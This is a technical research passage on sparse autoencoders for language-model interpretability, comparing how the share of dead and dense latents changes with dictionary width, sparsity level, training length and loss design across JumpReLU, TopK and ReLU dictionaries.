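The dead share rises with width in every row, but the pattern differs by architecture. In JumpReLU, it rises with each increase in width, and about three quarters or more of the latents are dead at 65,536 latents on Pythia. In TopK, almost none are dead up to 16,384 latents, but between 10% and 34% are dead at 65,536. In ReLU, more than a fifth are already dead at the smallest width, and the share rises by only a few percentage points after that.

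Only the TopK autoencoders match the labelled L0 exactly. The ReLU autoencoders become less sparse as they widen. In the row labelled 40 for Pythia, their L0 rises from 44 to 55 and then 59. At the highest level in the table, JumpReLU's L0 instead falls from 155 to 125. These changes are too small to explain the trends. The ReLU alive fraction on Pythia hardly changes with L0, and the JumpReLU alive fraction still falls from 62% to 22% in the top row, where L0 is 19 at all three widths.

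Differences between the evaluation and training text cannot explain the gap between architectures. They leave some working latents with nothing to respond to, but this happens in TopK dictionaries too. At an L0 of 20, 9.7% of the latents in the widest TopK dictionary on Pythia are silent for any reason, compared with 78% in the JumpReLU dictionary.

Differences in training are a more serious confound. Researchers normally train TopK autoencoders with AuxK, an auxiliary loss that sends gradient to dead latents, but use no equivalent for JumpReLU autoencoders. The SAEBench JumpReLU autoencoders also don't subtract the shared bias before encoding, whereas the ReLU and TopK ones do. The table therefore compares autoencoders that differ in more than their activation function.

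### Live latents as a power of width

The alive count (the alive fraction times the width) shows how many live latents a wider dictionary adds. At an L0 of about 20 on Pythia, the JumpReLU dictionaries have roughly 2,500, 6,700 and 14,400 live latents as width increases, and the TopK dictionaries have 4,100, 16,200 and 59,200. The JumpReLU dictionary with 65,536 latents has fewer live ones than the TopK dictionary a quarter of its size. Widening from 16,384 to 65,536 adds 49,152 latents, and the alive count rises by 88% of that number for TopK, 16% for JumpReLU and 65% for ReLU, which is measured at a somewhat higher L0.

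A power law summarizes this growth in one number:

$$n_{\text{alive}} \propto n^{a}, \qquad a = 1 + \frac{\ln(f_{65{,}536}/f_{4{,}096})}{\ln 16},$$

where *f* is the alive fraction at the width in the subscript. An exponent of 1 means that the live latents keep pace with the width, and an exponent of 0.5 means that quadrupling the width only doubles them. The three widths are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so a least-squares line has the same slope as the line between the two end points, and the middle width doesn't affect *a*.

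| Subject model | Nominal L0 | JumpReLU | TopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 20 | 0.63 | 0.96 | – |
| Pythia-160m | 40 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-160m | 80 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-160m | 160 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 0.80 | 0.95 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | 80 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 160 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

*Exponent* a *of the alive count, calculated from the alive fractions.*

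ReLU and TopK have nearly the same exponent in most rows, although ReLU has many more dead latents at the two smaller widths. If the same fraction of latents is dead at every width, the number of live latents still grows with an exponent of 1.

The exponents apply from 4,096 to 65,536 latents and are probably too high for wider dictionaries. A true power law would have a constant slope, but the slope already falls within this range. For JumpReLU on Pythia at an L0 of 20, it is 0.70 for the first quadrupling of width and 0.55 for the second. For TopK at an L0 of 160, it drops from 0.96 to 0.74.

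Shorter training can lower the exponent much further. In Naihin and Stambler's BatchTopK experiment, tripling the width produced only 1.4 times as many live latents, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.31. Their main dictionary had the same width and training length as the widest ones in SAEBench, and it had no dead latents.

### Why the ReLU share is nearly flat

The ReLU figures resemble the prediction for a constant shift, but the size of the dead fraction fits less well. With the 4.1 million evaluation tokens that Yin and colleagues used, the formula for initial death gives 25% dead when the mean offset ratio γ is about 7.5, and 21% when it is a little over 6. GPT-2's middle layers have a γ below 1, so Pythia and Gemma would both need unusually high values, and to almost the same degree.

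Early deaths during training are a more plausible cause. In Norton's ReLU runs on GPT-2, a higher learning rate killed many more latents, and most deaths came within the first 50 steps. Latents have not yet specialized at that stage, so the chance that one overshoots should depend little on dictionary size or final L0. Nobody has checked the early training steps of the SAEBench runs to confirm this.

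A ReLU dictionary does not always lose a quarter of its latents. Yin and colleagues also evaluated a ReLU autoencoder that Joseph Bloom had released for GPT-2 small, and 100.0% of its 24,576 latents were alive at an L0 of 51. GPT-2 small has 768 coordinates per activation, the same as Pythia-160m. At a similar L0, the SAEBench ReLU dictionaries for Pythia-160m on either side of this width have 73% and 67% of their latents alive. The evaluation text suits the GPT-2 autoencoder better, but it suits the Pythia TopK dictionaries no better than the ReLU ones, and the TopK dictionaries still have 99% alive at 16,384 latents, so the difference must come mainly from the subject model or the training recipe.

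### Width and sparsity together

With 500 million training tokens and an L0 of 20, the average latent fires 2.4 million times in a dictionary of 4,096 latents and 150,000 times in one of 65,536. If more latents die in wider dictionaries because the average latent fires less often, raising L0 in proportion to the width should stop the dead fraction from growing. The table includes pairs of dictionaries that test this, in which one has four times the width and four times the L0 of the other, so L0/*n* is the same.

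For JumpReLU on Gemma, the prediction holds quite well. The dictionary with 4,096 latents and an L0 of about 20 has 89.0% of its latents alive, and the one with 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 80 has 89.5%. In the next pair, with 16,384 and 65,536 latents, the figures are 71.9% and 66.8%. When L0 stays at about 20, the alive fraction falls by 17 percentage points from 4,096 to 16,384 latents and by 21 from 16,384 to 65,536. Most of the width effect therefore disappears when L0 grows in proportion to width, which keeps the average firing rate per latent the same.

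The results differ on Pythia, where the same pairs give 62% and 51% for the two narrower JumpReLU dictionaries, and 41% and 24% for the two wider ones. More surprisingly, with TopK at 65,536 latents, raising L0 from 20 to 160 lowers the alive fraction from 90% to 66%, even though the average latent fires eight times as often. On Gemma, the same change raises the alive fraction from 87% to 90%.

The contrast is probably due to the models' different activation dimensions. An L0 of 160 is 21% of Pythia's 768 dimensions but only 7% of Gemma's 2,304. The share of live latents in the widest TopK dictionary on Gemma also falls, to 71%, once L0 reaches 640, or 28% of the dimensions. When a token can use that many latents, a small set that fires on nearly every token can reconstruct most of the activation, leaving little error for the other latents to learn from. In dictionaries this wide, a higher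 L0 keeps latents alive only while it stays well below the model dimension.

The results for the two subject models are also closer when width is measured in multiples of the model dimension. At an L0 of 20, 62% of JumpReLU latents are alive on Pythia at 5 times the dimension, and 72% are alive on Gemma at 7 times. At 21 times on Pythia and 28 times on Gemma, the figures are 41% and 51%. Comparing the models at equal *n* exaggerates the difference. At 65,536 latents, 22% are alive on Pythia and 51% on Gemma. Some difference remains at similar multiples, and two models are too few to establish a rule.

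### Dictionaries with millions of latents

Dead latents also became much more common as width increased in the ReLU dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues found roughly 2% dead in the dictionary of about 1 million latents, 35% in the one of 4 million and 65% in the one of 34 million. That leaves about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live latents. The number of live latents grows as width to the power 0.70 in both steps, although the first step multiplies the width by four and the second by eight.

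That is far below the 0.96 of the SAEBench ReLU dictionaries. On Pythia and Gemma, most of the dead latents are already present at the smallest width, whereas the narrowest Claude dictionary has almost none.

Part of the rise may come from the fixed window of 10 million tokens. With the spread of densities assumed earlier (a standard deviation of a factor of ten) and an L0 of 300, about 1%, 4% and 18% of living latents at the three widths would not fire within the window and would be counted as dead. These figures would be larger if latents fire in bursts. So the window could explain a good part of the widest dictionary's dead share, but little of the 35% at 4 million latents.

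Training length is harder to assess. Templeton and colleagues chose the number of training steps for their widest dictionary to minimize loss for a fixed amount of computation, not to let every latent converge. In their analysis, the best width grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps as the computing budget increased, so following that rule gives each latent fewer firings during training as dictionaries grow wider. Templeton and colleagues expected better training procedures to reduce the number of dead latents.

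The TopK dictionary for GPT-4 supports that expectation. Gao and colleagues found that 7% of its 16 million latents were dead, which leaves about 15 million alive, more than in the Claude dictionary that is twice as wide. The two runs differ in activation function, initialization, auxiliary loss, subject model and probably training length, so we can't attribute the result to any one of them. But the GPT-4 run does show that most latents can stay alive in a dictionary many millions wide. TopK alone is unlikely to explain this, since up to 90% of latents died when Gao and colleagues used no remedies.

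### Other TopK releases

In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) found dead latents to be a minor problem in TopK autoencoders even without an auxiliary loss. They trained 256 autoencoders covering every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with about 32,000 or 128,000 latents and an L0 of 50. They regarded about 10% inactive latents as satisfactory and allowed for a higher share in wider dictionaries.

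Their window was only 100,000 tokens, a hundredth of the one Gao and colleagues used. The average latent in the narrower dictionaries fires about 150 times in that many tokens. With the spread of densities assumed above, about 13% of latents in the narrower dictionaries and more than a quarter in the wider ones would look dead even if all of them worked. An inactive share of 10% is therefore compatible with no dead latents, and we would expect the short window alone to make the inactive share rise with width.

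The claim is harder to reconcile with the 76% dead latents that Wang and colleagues later found on the attention output of layer 7 of the same model, at a similar width and L0. Llama Scope also covers that location, but it plots firing frequencies only for the residual stream, where dead latents are generally fewer. He and colleagues also reduced the number of active latents gradually at the start of training, after noticing that with a fixed number some latents did not fire until halfway through.

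The layer a dictionary is trained on can affect its dead fraction more than its width does. On the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues' dictionaries of equal width and L0 had 0.3% dead latents at one layer and 46% at another. Among the SAEBench dictionaries with an L0 of 160 or less, the dead fraction varies by at most 64 percentage points over a sixteenfold increase in width, for JumpReLU on Pythia. For TopK on Gemma, it varies by at most 13 points. SAEBench's results here cover only one layer per model, so the exponents could be quite different a few layers away.

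Small TopK dictionaries can avoid dead latents. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on two sets of vectors, one representing abstracts of astronomy papers and the other abstracts of computer science papers. The dictionaries had about 3,000 to 14,000 latents, or two to nine times the dimension of the vectors, and *k* ranged from 16 to 128. Every latent in every dictionary fired on at least one abstract.

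This result is hard to achieve with data sets of only 272,000 and 153,000 abstracts. However, the auxiliary loss started to help a latent once it had been inactive for one full pass through the data, the same period O'Neill and colleagues used to count dead latents. Training therefore targeted almost exactly what they measured. They also removed the mean from the vectors beforehand, so no constant shift could kill latents at the start.

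### JumpReLU dictionaries with few dead latents

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU autoencoders with 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B and consistently found few dead latents. This seems to contradict SAEBench, whose JumpReLU dictionaries for the smaller Gemma 2 2B are half as wide but have 28% to 49% dead latents at comparable sparsity.

Resampling, which periodically gives dead latents new weights, is not the reason, because Rajamanoharan and colleagues didn't use it for JumpReLU. They resampled only the Gated SAEs trained with the original loss, and around 40% of the latents in those were dead at layer 20. Differences in counting are also too small to be the reason. The shorter window and unfamiliar text in the SAEBench evaluation can make live latents look dead, but only 13% of latents were silent in the widest TopK dictionary on Gemma at an L0 of 20, which puts a rough upper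 limit on this effect.

The subject model could matter, as the gap between Pythia and Gemma-2-2B suggests. But the dictionary with 131,072 latents is 37 times as wide as the model dimension of Gemma 2 9B, while the widest SAEBench dictionary on Gemma-2-2B is 28 times as wide as that model's dimension. Given the trend across the SAEBench models, the larger dictionary should therefore have more dead latents.

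The remaining possible explanation is the amount of training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained on 8 billion tokens, about 16 times as many as SAEBench. At an L0 of 20, the average latent in their dictionary fires 1.2 million times during training. On a logarithmic scale, this is midway between the averages for the SAEBench dictionaries with 4,096 and 16,384 latents, which have 11% and 28% dead on Gemma-2-2B. If the dead fraction depended only on the number of firings, about 20% of the latents in their dictionary should be dead at this L0, and the same interpolation gives about 5% at an L0 of 80. More training could therefore explain most of the disagreement among the less sparse dictionaries and a good part of it among the sparsest.

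Results from outside language modelling support the idea that training length affects the dead fraction. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* found that the amount of data TopK autoencoders needed before 90% of their latents were alive followed an approximate power law in *k*, and that the curve shifted with width. Measuring the dead fraction after a fixed number of tokens therefore compares dictionaries at different stages of recovery. However, these autoencoders had an auxiliary loss that kept sending gradient to dead latents, and JumpReLU has no comparable mechanism.

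Without such a loss, training on more tokens helps only if dead latents can revive some other way. A shared bias subtracted before encoding can revive them, because changes to it during training shift every latent's pre-activation. Rajamanoharan and colleagues subtracted this bias, but the SAEBench JumpReLU autoencoders don't. The pre-activation of a dead latent in the SAEBench autoencoders therefore depends only on its own weights and encoder bias, which receive no gradient. Once such a latent has fallen well below its threshold on every token, it should stay dead however long training lasts.

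The number of firings per batch supports the same conclusion. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used batches of 4,096 tokens, and SAEBench used batches of 2,048. At an L0 of 20, the average latent fires 0.63 times per batch in both the 131,072-latent dictionary and SAEBench's dictionary of 65,536. If latents die because of long gaps between updates and nothing revives them, the two dictionaries should lose similar shares. They don't, which suggests that either the longer run allowed latents to recover or other parts of the recipe, such as the learning rate, kept them from dying.

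The case for the shared bias is still indirect. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues removed the subtraction, performance stayed the same or became slightly worse, which doesn't suggest that large numbers of latents died. Settling the matter would take four runs at one width, two on 500 million tokens and two on 8 billion, with and without the subtraction in each case.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a newer release, makes it possible to measure the JumpReLU exponent over a much larger range of widths. Its JumpReLU autoencoders were trained on Google's Gemma 3 models with the same learning rate and bias subtraction. At four layers of each of five models, the residual-stream dictionaries come in four widths from about 16,000 to 1 million latents, with target L0 values of 10, 50 and 150. A penalty on deviations from the target keeps L0 from drifting as the width grows.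 The autoencoders are also penalized for very dense latents and learn nested dictionaries, so their exponent might not match that of a plain JumpReLU autoencoder.

The window would need to be longer than usual. In the dictionary with 1 million latents and an L0 of 10, the average latent fires about 95 times in 10 million tokens, and with the spread of densities assumed above, 17% of living latents would look dead. A window of 100 million tokens would reduce this to about 3%.

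## Where dense latents come from and how many there are

TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders usually contain some latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. Training keeps such a latent if its firings remove enough reconstruction error. The amount required per firing depends on the loss, but in both designs it falls as L0 rises, so dense latents become more common in less sparse dictionaries.

### What a firing costs under each loss

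When a latent with a unit-length decoder column fires with output *z*, it lowers the squared error on that token by 2*az* − *z*², where *a* is the component of the remaining error along that column. Without a penalty, the best output is *a*, which lowers the squared error by *a*². The table shows how each design changes this gain. For TopK, *b* is the strength of the signal that the latent displaces from the top *k*, and we assume the two signals are perpendicular.

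| Design | Best output | Net gain from firing |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | *a* − λ/2 | (*a* − λ/2)² |
| JumpReLU with L0 penalty | *a* | *a*² − λ |
| TopK | *a* | *a*² − *b*² |

We can compare the designs by choosing coefficients so that a signal of strength 1 gives zero net gain: λ = 2 for L1, λ = 1 for L0 and *b* = 1 for TopK. A signal of strength 5 then removes 25 units of error before any penalty. Subtracting one unit for either the L0 penalty or the lost TopK slot leaves a net gain of 24. Under L1 the net gain is only 16, because the penalty grows with the output and also makes the output too small. For a dense latent with a strong signal, this reduction applies on a large share of all tokens.

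An L1 penalty also encourages merging signals more than an L0 penalty does. Suppose a dense signal of strength 5 appears together with a rarer one of strength 5 in a perpendicular direction. Two separate latents have a total output of 10, whereas a single latent pointing midway between them has an output of about 7.1. With the coefficients above, merging reduces the L1 penalty by about 5.9 units but the L0 penalty by only 1. L1 training therefore favours spreading a dense signal over many rarer latents, although a merged latent fits only those tokens on which the two signals keep the same ratio.

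In a JumpReLU autoencoder, the L0 penalty acts only through the thresholds, and all other parameters learn from reconstruction error alone. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived how the expected loss changes with the threshold of latent *i*:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[\,I_i \mid h_i = \theta_i\,] - \lambda\big)\, f_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i = 2\theta_i\, v_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}).$$

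*I<sub>i</sub>* measures the error that the latent removes when its pre-activation is at the threshold, and *f<sub>i</sub>* is the probability density of that pre-activation. Training raises the threshold if these weakest firings remove less than λ and lowers it if they remove more. This adjustment doesn't depend on the share of tokens on which the latent fires, so a latent that fires on half of all tokens survives as long as its weakest firings remove at least λ.

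The same holds for the dictionary as a whole, as Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith (2025) point out in *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*. The average L0 penalty is λ times the sum of all densities, so it controls their mean but not their spread. One latent that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as 1,000 latents that each fire on one token in 2,000. They add that fixing *k* in a TopK autoencoder has the same limitation. Their remedy is an extra penalty on the square of each latent's density. For signals of a given strength, L1 also grows only in proportion to density, so any protection it gives against dense latents comes from its dependence on magnitude.

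In a TopK autoencoder, a larger *k* makes it easier for a latent to fire. On each token where it fires, a dense latent must be stronger than the twentieth-strongest other latent when *k* is 20, but only stronger than the 640th, which contributes very little, when *k* is 640. Lowering λ in a JumpReLU autoencoder similarly reduces the penalty for each active latent and raises L0.

Training the same JumpReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty instead of L0 would test the penalty's role directly. Its designers tried this and got a worse trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. In the online discussion of *JumpReLU SAEs + Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, one of them guessed that the change would also remove the very dense latents, but they had not checked.

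### How many latents are dense

On Gemma 2 9B, Gated dictionaries had fewer dense latents than TopK and JumpReLU ones. This fits the difference in penalty, since Gated dictionaries use an L1-type penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared dictionaries that damaged the language model's predictions equally little, so the L0 values could differ. JumpReLU dictionaries had about as many dense latents as TopK ones, or fewer. In every dictionary, dense latents made up less than 0.06% of the 131,072 latents, or at most 78.

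Cunningham and Conerly (2024) of Anthropic published counts at lower thresholds in *Comparing TopK and Gated SAEs to Standard SAEs*. The "standard" SAEs use a ReLU with an L1 penalty.

| Autoencoder | L0 | Latents above 1% density | Latents above 0.1% density |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| Standard | 38 | 13 | 360 |

*Latents above two density thresholds, as counted by Cunningham and Conerly.*

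The TopK autoencoder with an L0 of 20 has four times as many latents that are active more than 1% of the time as the standard one, even though it is sparser overall. Raising *k* from 20 to 50 multiplies the count by almost five. With *k* = 100, Cunningham and Conerly found dozens of latents active more than 10% of the time. They write that Gated autoencoders also have more dense latents than standard ones, but their table supports this only at the 0.1% threshold.

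The number of latents above one density threshold can also rise while the number above another falls. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) compared three designs at an L0 of 32, one of which uses gradients from the language model to choose the active latents. That design had the most latents with a density above 10% and the fewest above 1%. Its median density was 0.24%, compared with 0.43% for TopK. A typical latent can therefore become more specific while the number of very dense latents grows.

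Some dense latents recur across dictionaries. Gao and colleagues inspected the densest latents of many autoencoders for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with different widths and training methods. The two densest were always the same. One, active on about 40% of tokens, fires more strongly as the text goes on, and the other, active on about 35%, fires more strongly near the beginning. Gao and colleagues think both would fire even more often if TopK did not cut off their weaker activations.

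The third latent fires on about 30% of tokens, most strongly on the first token of a text. The texts were 64 tokens long, so first tokens make up under 2% of all tokens, and about 95% of this latent's firings occur elsewhere. Those firings are much weaker and seem to have no common meaning. Gao and colleagues suspect they come from interference with the first-token direction. A fourth latent fires on about 20% of tokens, most strongly on repetitive text such as series of dates or chess notation, but a random sample of its firings looks unrelated.

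If the same few dense latents appear at every width, their number should stay roughly constant while their share of the dictionary falls. A rough comparison between two models fits this. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's earlier release of JumpReLU autoencoders for Gemma 2. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, they found 21 dense latents of one type. These were 20% of all the dense latents, which implies a total of about 105, or 0.6% of the dictionary. That share is ten times the upper limit for the 131,072-latent dictionaries on Gemma 2 9B, but the number is similar. However, the models and layers differ, and dense latents are more common in the last two layers of Gemma 2 2B than in the middle.

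Nobody seems to have published a systematic curve of the dense fraction against width, for Gemma Scope or any other release. The closest result covers only dense latents aligned with the direction of greatest variance. Sun and colleagues compared dictionaries of different widths and L0 values at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and found a few of these latents in each. Changing the width or the L0 neither removed them nor added many. Sun and colleagues took their Gemma Scope densities from Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing latents, so it may be possible to count dense latents at several widths without training anything new.

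### When L0 approaches the model dimension

At very high L0, most live latents can be dense. The average density of a live latent is L0 divided by the number of live latents. Some of the SAEBench autoencoders for Pythia-160m, whose activations have 768 dimensions, have an L0 of about 320 or 640.

| Design | Nominal L0 | Live latents | Average density of a live latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 320 | 2,700 / 7,600 / 16,700 | 12% / 4% / 2% |
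| TopK | 640 | 950 / 1,100 / 1,700 | 67% / 57% / 38% |
| JumpReLU | 320 | 2,600 / 4,300 / 5,700 | 12% / 7% / 5% |
| JumpReLU | 640 | 1,050 / 1,150 / 1,100 | 60% / 53% / 55% |
| ReLU | 640 | 3,100 / 12,300 / 46,100 | 11% / 4% / 1% |

*Pythia-160m at widths of 4,096 / 16,384 / 65,536, calculated from the alive fractions measured by Yin and colleagues. The actual L0 of the ReLU dictionaries in the last row is 336, 501 and about 650.*

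At an L0 of 640, adding 61,440 latents to a TopK dictionary adds only about 750 live ones, and adding them to a JumpReLU dictionary adds almost none. The number of live latents scales as width to the power 0.21 for TopK and 0.02 for JumpReLU, compared with 0.85 and 0.45 at an L0 of 160. At an L0 of 640, live latents fire on between a third and two thirds of all tokens on average.

These dictionaries resemble the solutions Gao and colleagues worried about, which work much like principal component analysis. In GPT-2 small, which also has 768 dimensions, they found many dense latents from about *k* = 256, and especially at *k* = 512, where reconstruction error also became much less sensitive to width. Similarly, the TopK error of the Pythia dictionaries at an L0 of 640 is almost the same at all three widths.

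Some of this density is unavoidable in a narrow dictionary. With 2,048 latents and *k* = 512, the mean density is 25% whatever the autoencoder learns. Latents in the widest Pythia dictionary could fire much less often, because an L0 of 640 spread over 65,536 latents gives a mean density of only 1%. But training leaves nearly all of those latents dead, and the autoencoder uses a few dense ones instead.

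The number of live latents also suggests that they act as a basis for the whole space. Latent outputs cannot be negative, so each perpendicular axis needs two latents, one for each direction, or 1,536 in 768 dimensions. If the latents don't have to lie along perpendicular axes, 769 are enough to reach every point. The 950 to 1,700 live latents are in or just above this range. Nobody has compared their directions with the principal components of Pythia's activations, so the match with Gao and colleagues' account is based only on these counts and densities.

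A high L0 alone is not enough to cause the collapse. At a width of 65,536 and an L0 of about 650, the ReLU dictionary has 46,100 live latents, compared with 1,700 for TopK, and its reconstruction error is nearly seven times TopK's. We would expect both differences if L1 penalizes strong, dense signals heavily, but the autoencoders' training also differed in other ways.

In a further experiment, Yin and colleagues started from the weights of trained dictionaries, replaced the ReLU with an adjustable function and the L1 penalty with one that holds L0 near its original value, and trained for another 20.5 million tokens. In the widest, least sparse dictionary, the error fell from 1.07 to 0.14 hundredths of a unit and the number of live latents fell from 46,100 to about 24,300, even though they used an auxiliary loss to prevent latents from dying. At 4,096 and 16,384 latents, however, the same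 procedure increased the number of live latents. The result therefore supports the role of L1 only where the dictionary has far more latents than a dense solution needs.

The threshold for the dense regime depends on L0 relative to the model dimension. An L0 of 640 is 83% of the dimension on Pythia but 28% on Gemma-2-2B. At that L0, the average live latent in the widest TopK dictionary on Gemma-2-2B fires on only 1.4% of tokens. In GPT-2 small, *k* = 256 is 33% of the dimension and *k* = 512 is 67%.

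Gao and colleagues found latents noticeably harder to interpret in dense solutions with *k* = 512, and removing one no longer had a sparse effect on the language model's predictions. One of their automatic scores still rated the latents in the dictionary with 2,048 latents and *k* = 512 as easy to explain. However, that score checks only whether an explanation predicts when a latent fires, which is trivial for a latent that fires almost everywhere.

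### Evidence that dense latents are errors

Researchers disagree about whether the dense latents that remain at moderate L0 are errors. One reason to think they are errors is that they are hard to interpret. Cunningham and Conerly found that the dozens of latents above 10% density at *k* = 100 were largely uninterpretable. Some runs with high *k* also had several latents between 20% and 50% density with no clear explanation.

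They also examined the densest latents in a sparser dictionary, with 256,000 latents and *k* = 20, and judged the latents of such low-L0 runs to be at least as good as those of standard autoencoders. They concluded that dense latents are pathological at high L0 but don't seem to be at low L0, and recommended aiming for sparser dictionaries. Rajamanoharan and colleagues likewise found dense JumpReLU latents less interpretable than others, though this improved somewhat as the dictionaries became sparser.

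Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith found a similar trend with automatic scores. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent from examples, then used it to predict the latent's activations on new text. The score measured how well the predictions matched the actual activations. In their dictionaries of 131,072 latents for Gemma 2 9B, denser latents scored lower at every level of sparsity.

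Average interpretability scores tend to hide the effect of dense latents. If less than 0.06% of latents are dense, a random sample of 1,000 contains fewer than one on average. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used samples of this size or smaller when they found that TopK, JumpReLU and Gated latents were about equally interpretable, so their result provides almost no evidence about dense latents. The later work therefore also weights each latent's score by its density, which comes closer to measuring how interpretable the latents active on a typical token are.

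In the discussion under *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a reader objected that dense latents might be hard to interpret because they are axes of a space that the language model uses on most tokens. Each latent would then fire often and look meaningless on its own, even though the space as a whole is meaningful. Forcing the autoencoder to replace dense latents with rarer ones could raise interpretability scores while making the dictionary a worse description of the model. The researchers agreed that this was plausible and presented their penalty as a proof of concept.

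### Removing the dense directions and retraining

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the activations. They trained TopK autoencoders on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, using one billion tokens of web text. They then removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents' decoder directions from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. As a control, they trained a third autoencoder after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. They ran the experiment at widths of 16,384 and 32,768.

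Almost no new dense latents appeared in the remaining dimensions at either width, whereas the control autoencoders still learned many. If the training procedure produced dense latents regardless of the data, new ones should have appeared there too. The number of dense latents in each run levelled off within about 100,000 steps, so longer training does not get rid of them.

The experiment therefore shows that dense latents depend on particular directions in the activations, but not that the language model represents a concept along each one. An autoencoder that assigned dense latents to high-variance directions, regardless of their meaning, would give the same result, because removing the directions also removes their variance. The control matched the number of latents removed but apparently not the variance. Sun and colleagues have some evidence against the simplest version of this variance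 explanation. One opposed pair of latents usually reconstructs most of the first principal component, but the other dense latents lie mostly outside the top five components.

A constant offset in the activations may also produce dense latents, as well as dead ones. Sun and colleagues found a group of dense latents closely aligned with the autoencoder's bias. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop abstract on closely related experiments, also lists this alignment as a distinctive property of dense latents. If some of these latents compensate for a bias that has not reached the mean of the activations, removing their subspace would remove both the offset and those latents.

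The experiment also kept the loss fixed. The comparison between TopK, JumpReLU and Gated autoencoders on Gemma 2 9B shows that changing the loss can greatly change the number of dense latents on the same activations. The activations contain directions that are useful on many tokens, and the loss determines whether training favours giving such a direction its own dense latent. Dense latents therefore depend on both the activations and the loss, so classifying them as either artefacts or features is incomplete.

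Even if the dense subspace is meaningful, the individual latents may not be. According to the workshop abstract, autoencoders trained from different random starting points find the same dense subspace but different dense latents within it. Sun and colleagues' explanation is that true dense features would be present together on most tokens, so mixtures of them reconstruct the activations as well as the features themselves do, and sparsity does little to separate them.

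### Why dense latents come in opposed pairs

Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Gao and colleagues often found such pairs among the ten densest latents in their GPT-2 dictionaries. The first-token and repetition latents always seemed to have an opposite, and the less dense latent in a pair always looked uninterpretable. They conjectured that training had failed to find a good solution, and that the denser latent sometimes fires when it shouldn't and its opposite fires to cancel the error.

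Sun and colleagues interpret the pairs differently. A latent's output can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line. They scored each latent *i* by

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\, \cos(w_i, w_j)\,\cos(v_i, v_j),$$

where *w* and *v* are the encoder and decoder directions. The score is close to 1 if another latent is nearly opposite in both respects. (Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but Sun and colleagues checked for these and found none.) Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The relation between density and the score held for both TopK and JumpReLU, on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B.

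If the two latents in a pair cancel a mistake, both must fire on the same token, whereas if they encode the two sides of one quantity, they should fire on different tokens. The workshop abstract reports that most dense latents have an opposite with which they never fire, which favours the second interpretation. However, opposite encoder directions make joint firing unlikely under either interpretation, because whatever raises one pre-activation lowers the other.

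Gao and colleagues' pairs might still be different. The researchers reported opposite decoder directions but did not mention the encoders, and two latents with opposite decoders can fire together. Counting how often both members of a pair fire on the same token in their published GPT-2 dictionaries would show whether the pairs differ.

### What dense latents respond to

The best evidence that some dense latents are meaningful comes from identifying what they do. Sun and colleagues used automatic tests to sort the dense latents in Gemma Scope's 16,384-latent dictionaries into six classes. The classes depend on the layer, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

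In early layers, many dense latents track position. Sun and colleagues projected activations from 5,000 texts onto each latent's decoder direction and looked for rank correlations above 0.4 between these projections and the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text. Latents that track position in a sentence or paragraph are common before layer 10, while those that track position in the whole text occur throughout the model and resemble the two densest latents in GPT-2. A language model can use positional information on every token, for instance to predict when a sentence will end, so it makes sense for these latents to be dense.

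Latents in another early class separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from other words. Whether a token belongs to one of these parts of speech is a fairly loose predictor of whether the latent fires, with an AUC of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In the middle layers, some latents fire on long stretches of text and seem to mean different things in different documents. A pair of latents at layer 12 switched between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one document, and between health care and a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one side of a pair while the model continued a text, and had a second language model judge which side the continuation resembled.

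For the eleven most successful pairs, the judge could not decide in 2% to 5% of cases when the comparison examples came from the same document, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other documents. Sun and colleagues suggest that these directions track whichever topic is active, though they can't rule out a fixed property too abstract for people to recognize.

The last layer has two further classes. Latents in one class lie mostly in directions that barely affect which token the model predicts next. They make up 40% of dense latents at layer 25, and some of them influence the model's confidence. Removing the direction of one pair of these latents made the predictions less spread out. The effect shrank substantially when the researchers froze the normalization step that rescales activations before the prediction, which suggests that the model adjusts its confidence through that step. This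 is causal evidence that the direction affects confidence, but other latents in the class had a negligible effect.

The second class raises or lowers the probability of many tokens that begin with the same letter. It accounts for another 20% of the dense latents at layer 25, the 21 mentioned earlier. The ablation experiment used this layer, where latents related to the model's output are unusually common, so its result may not hold in the middle layers.

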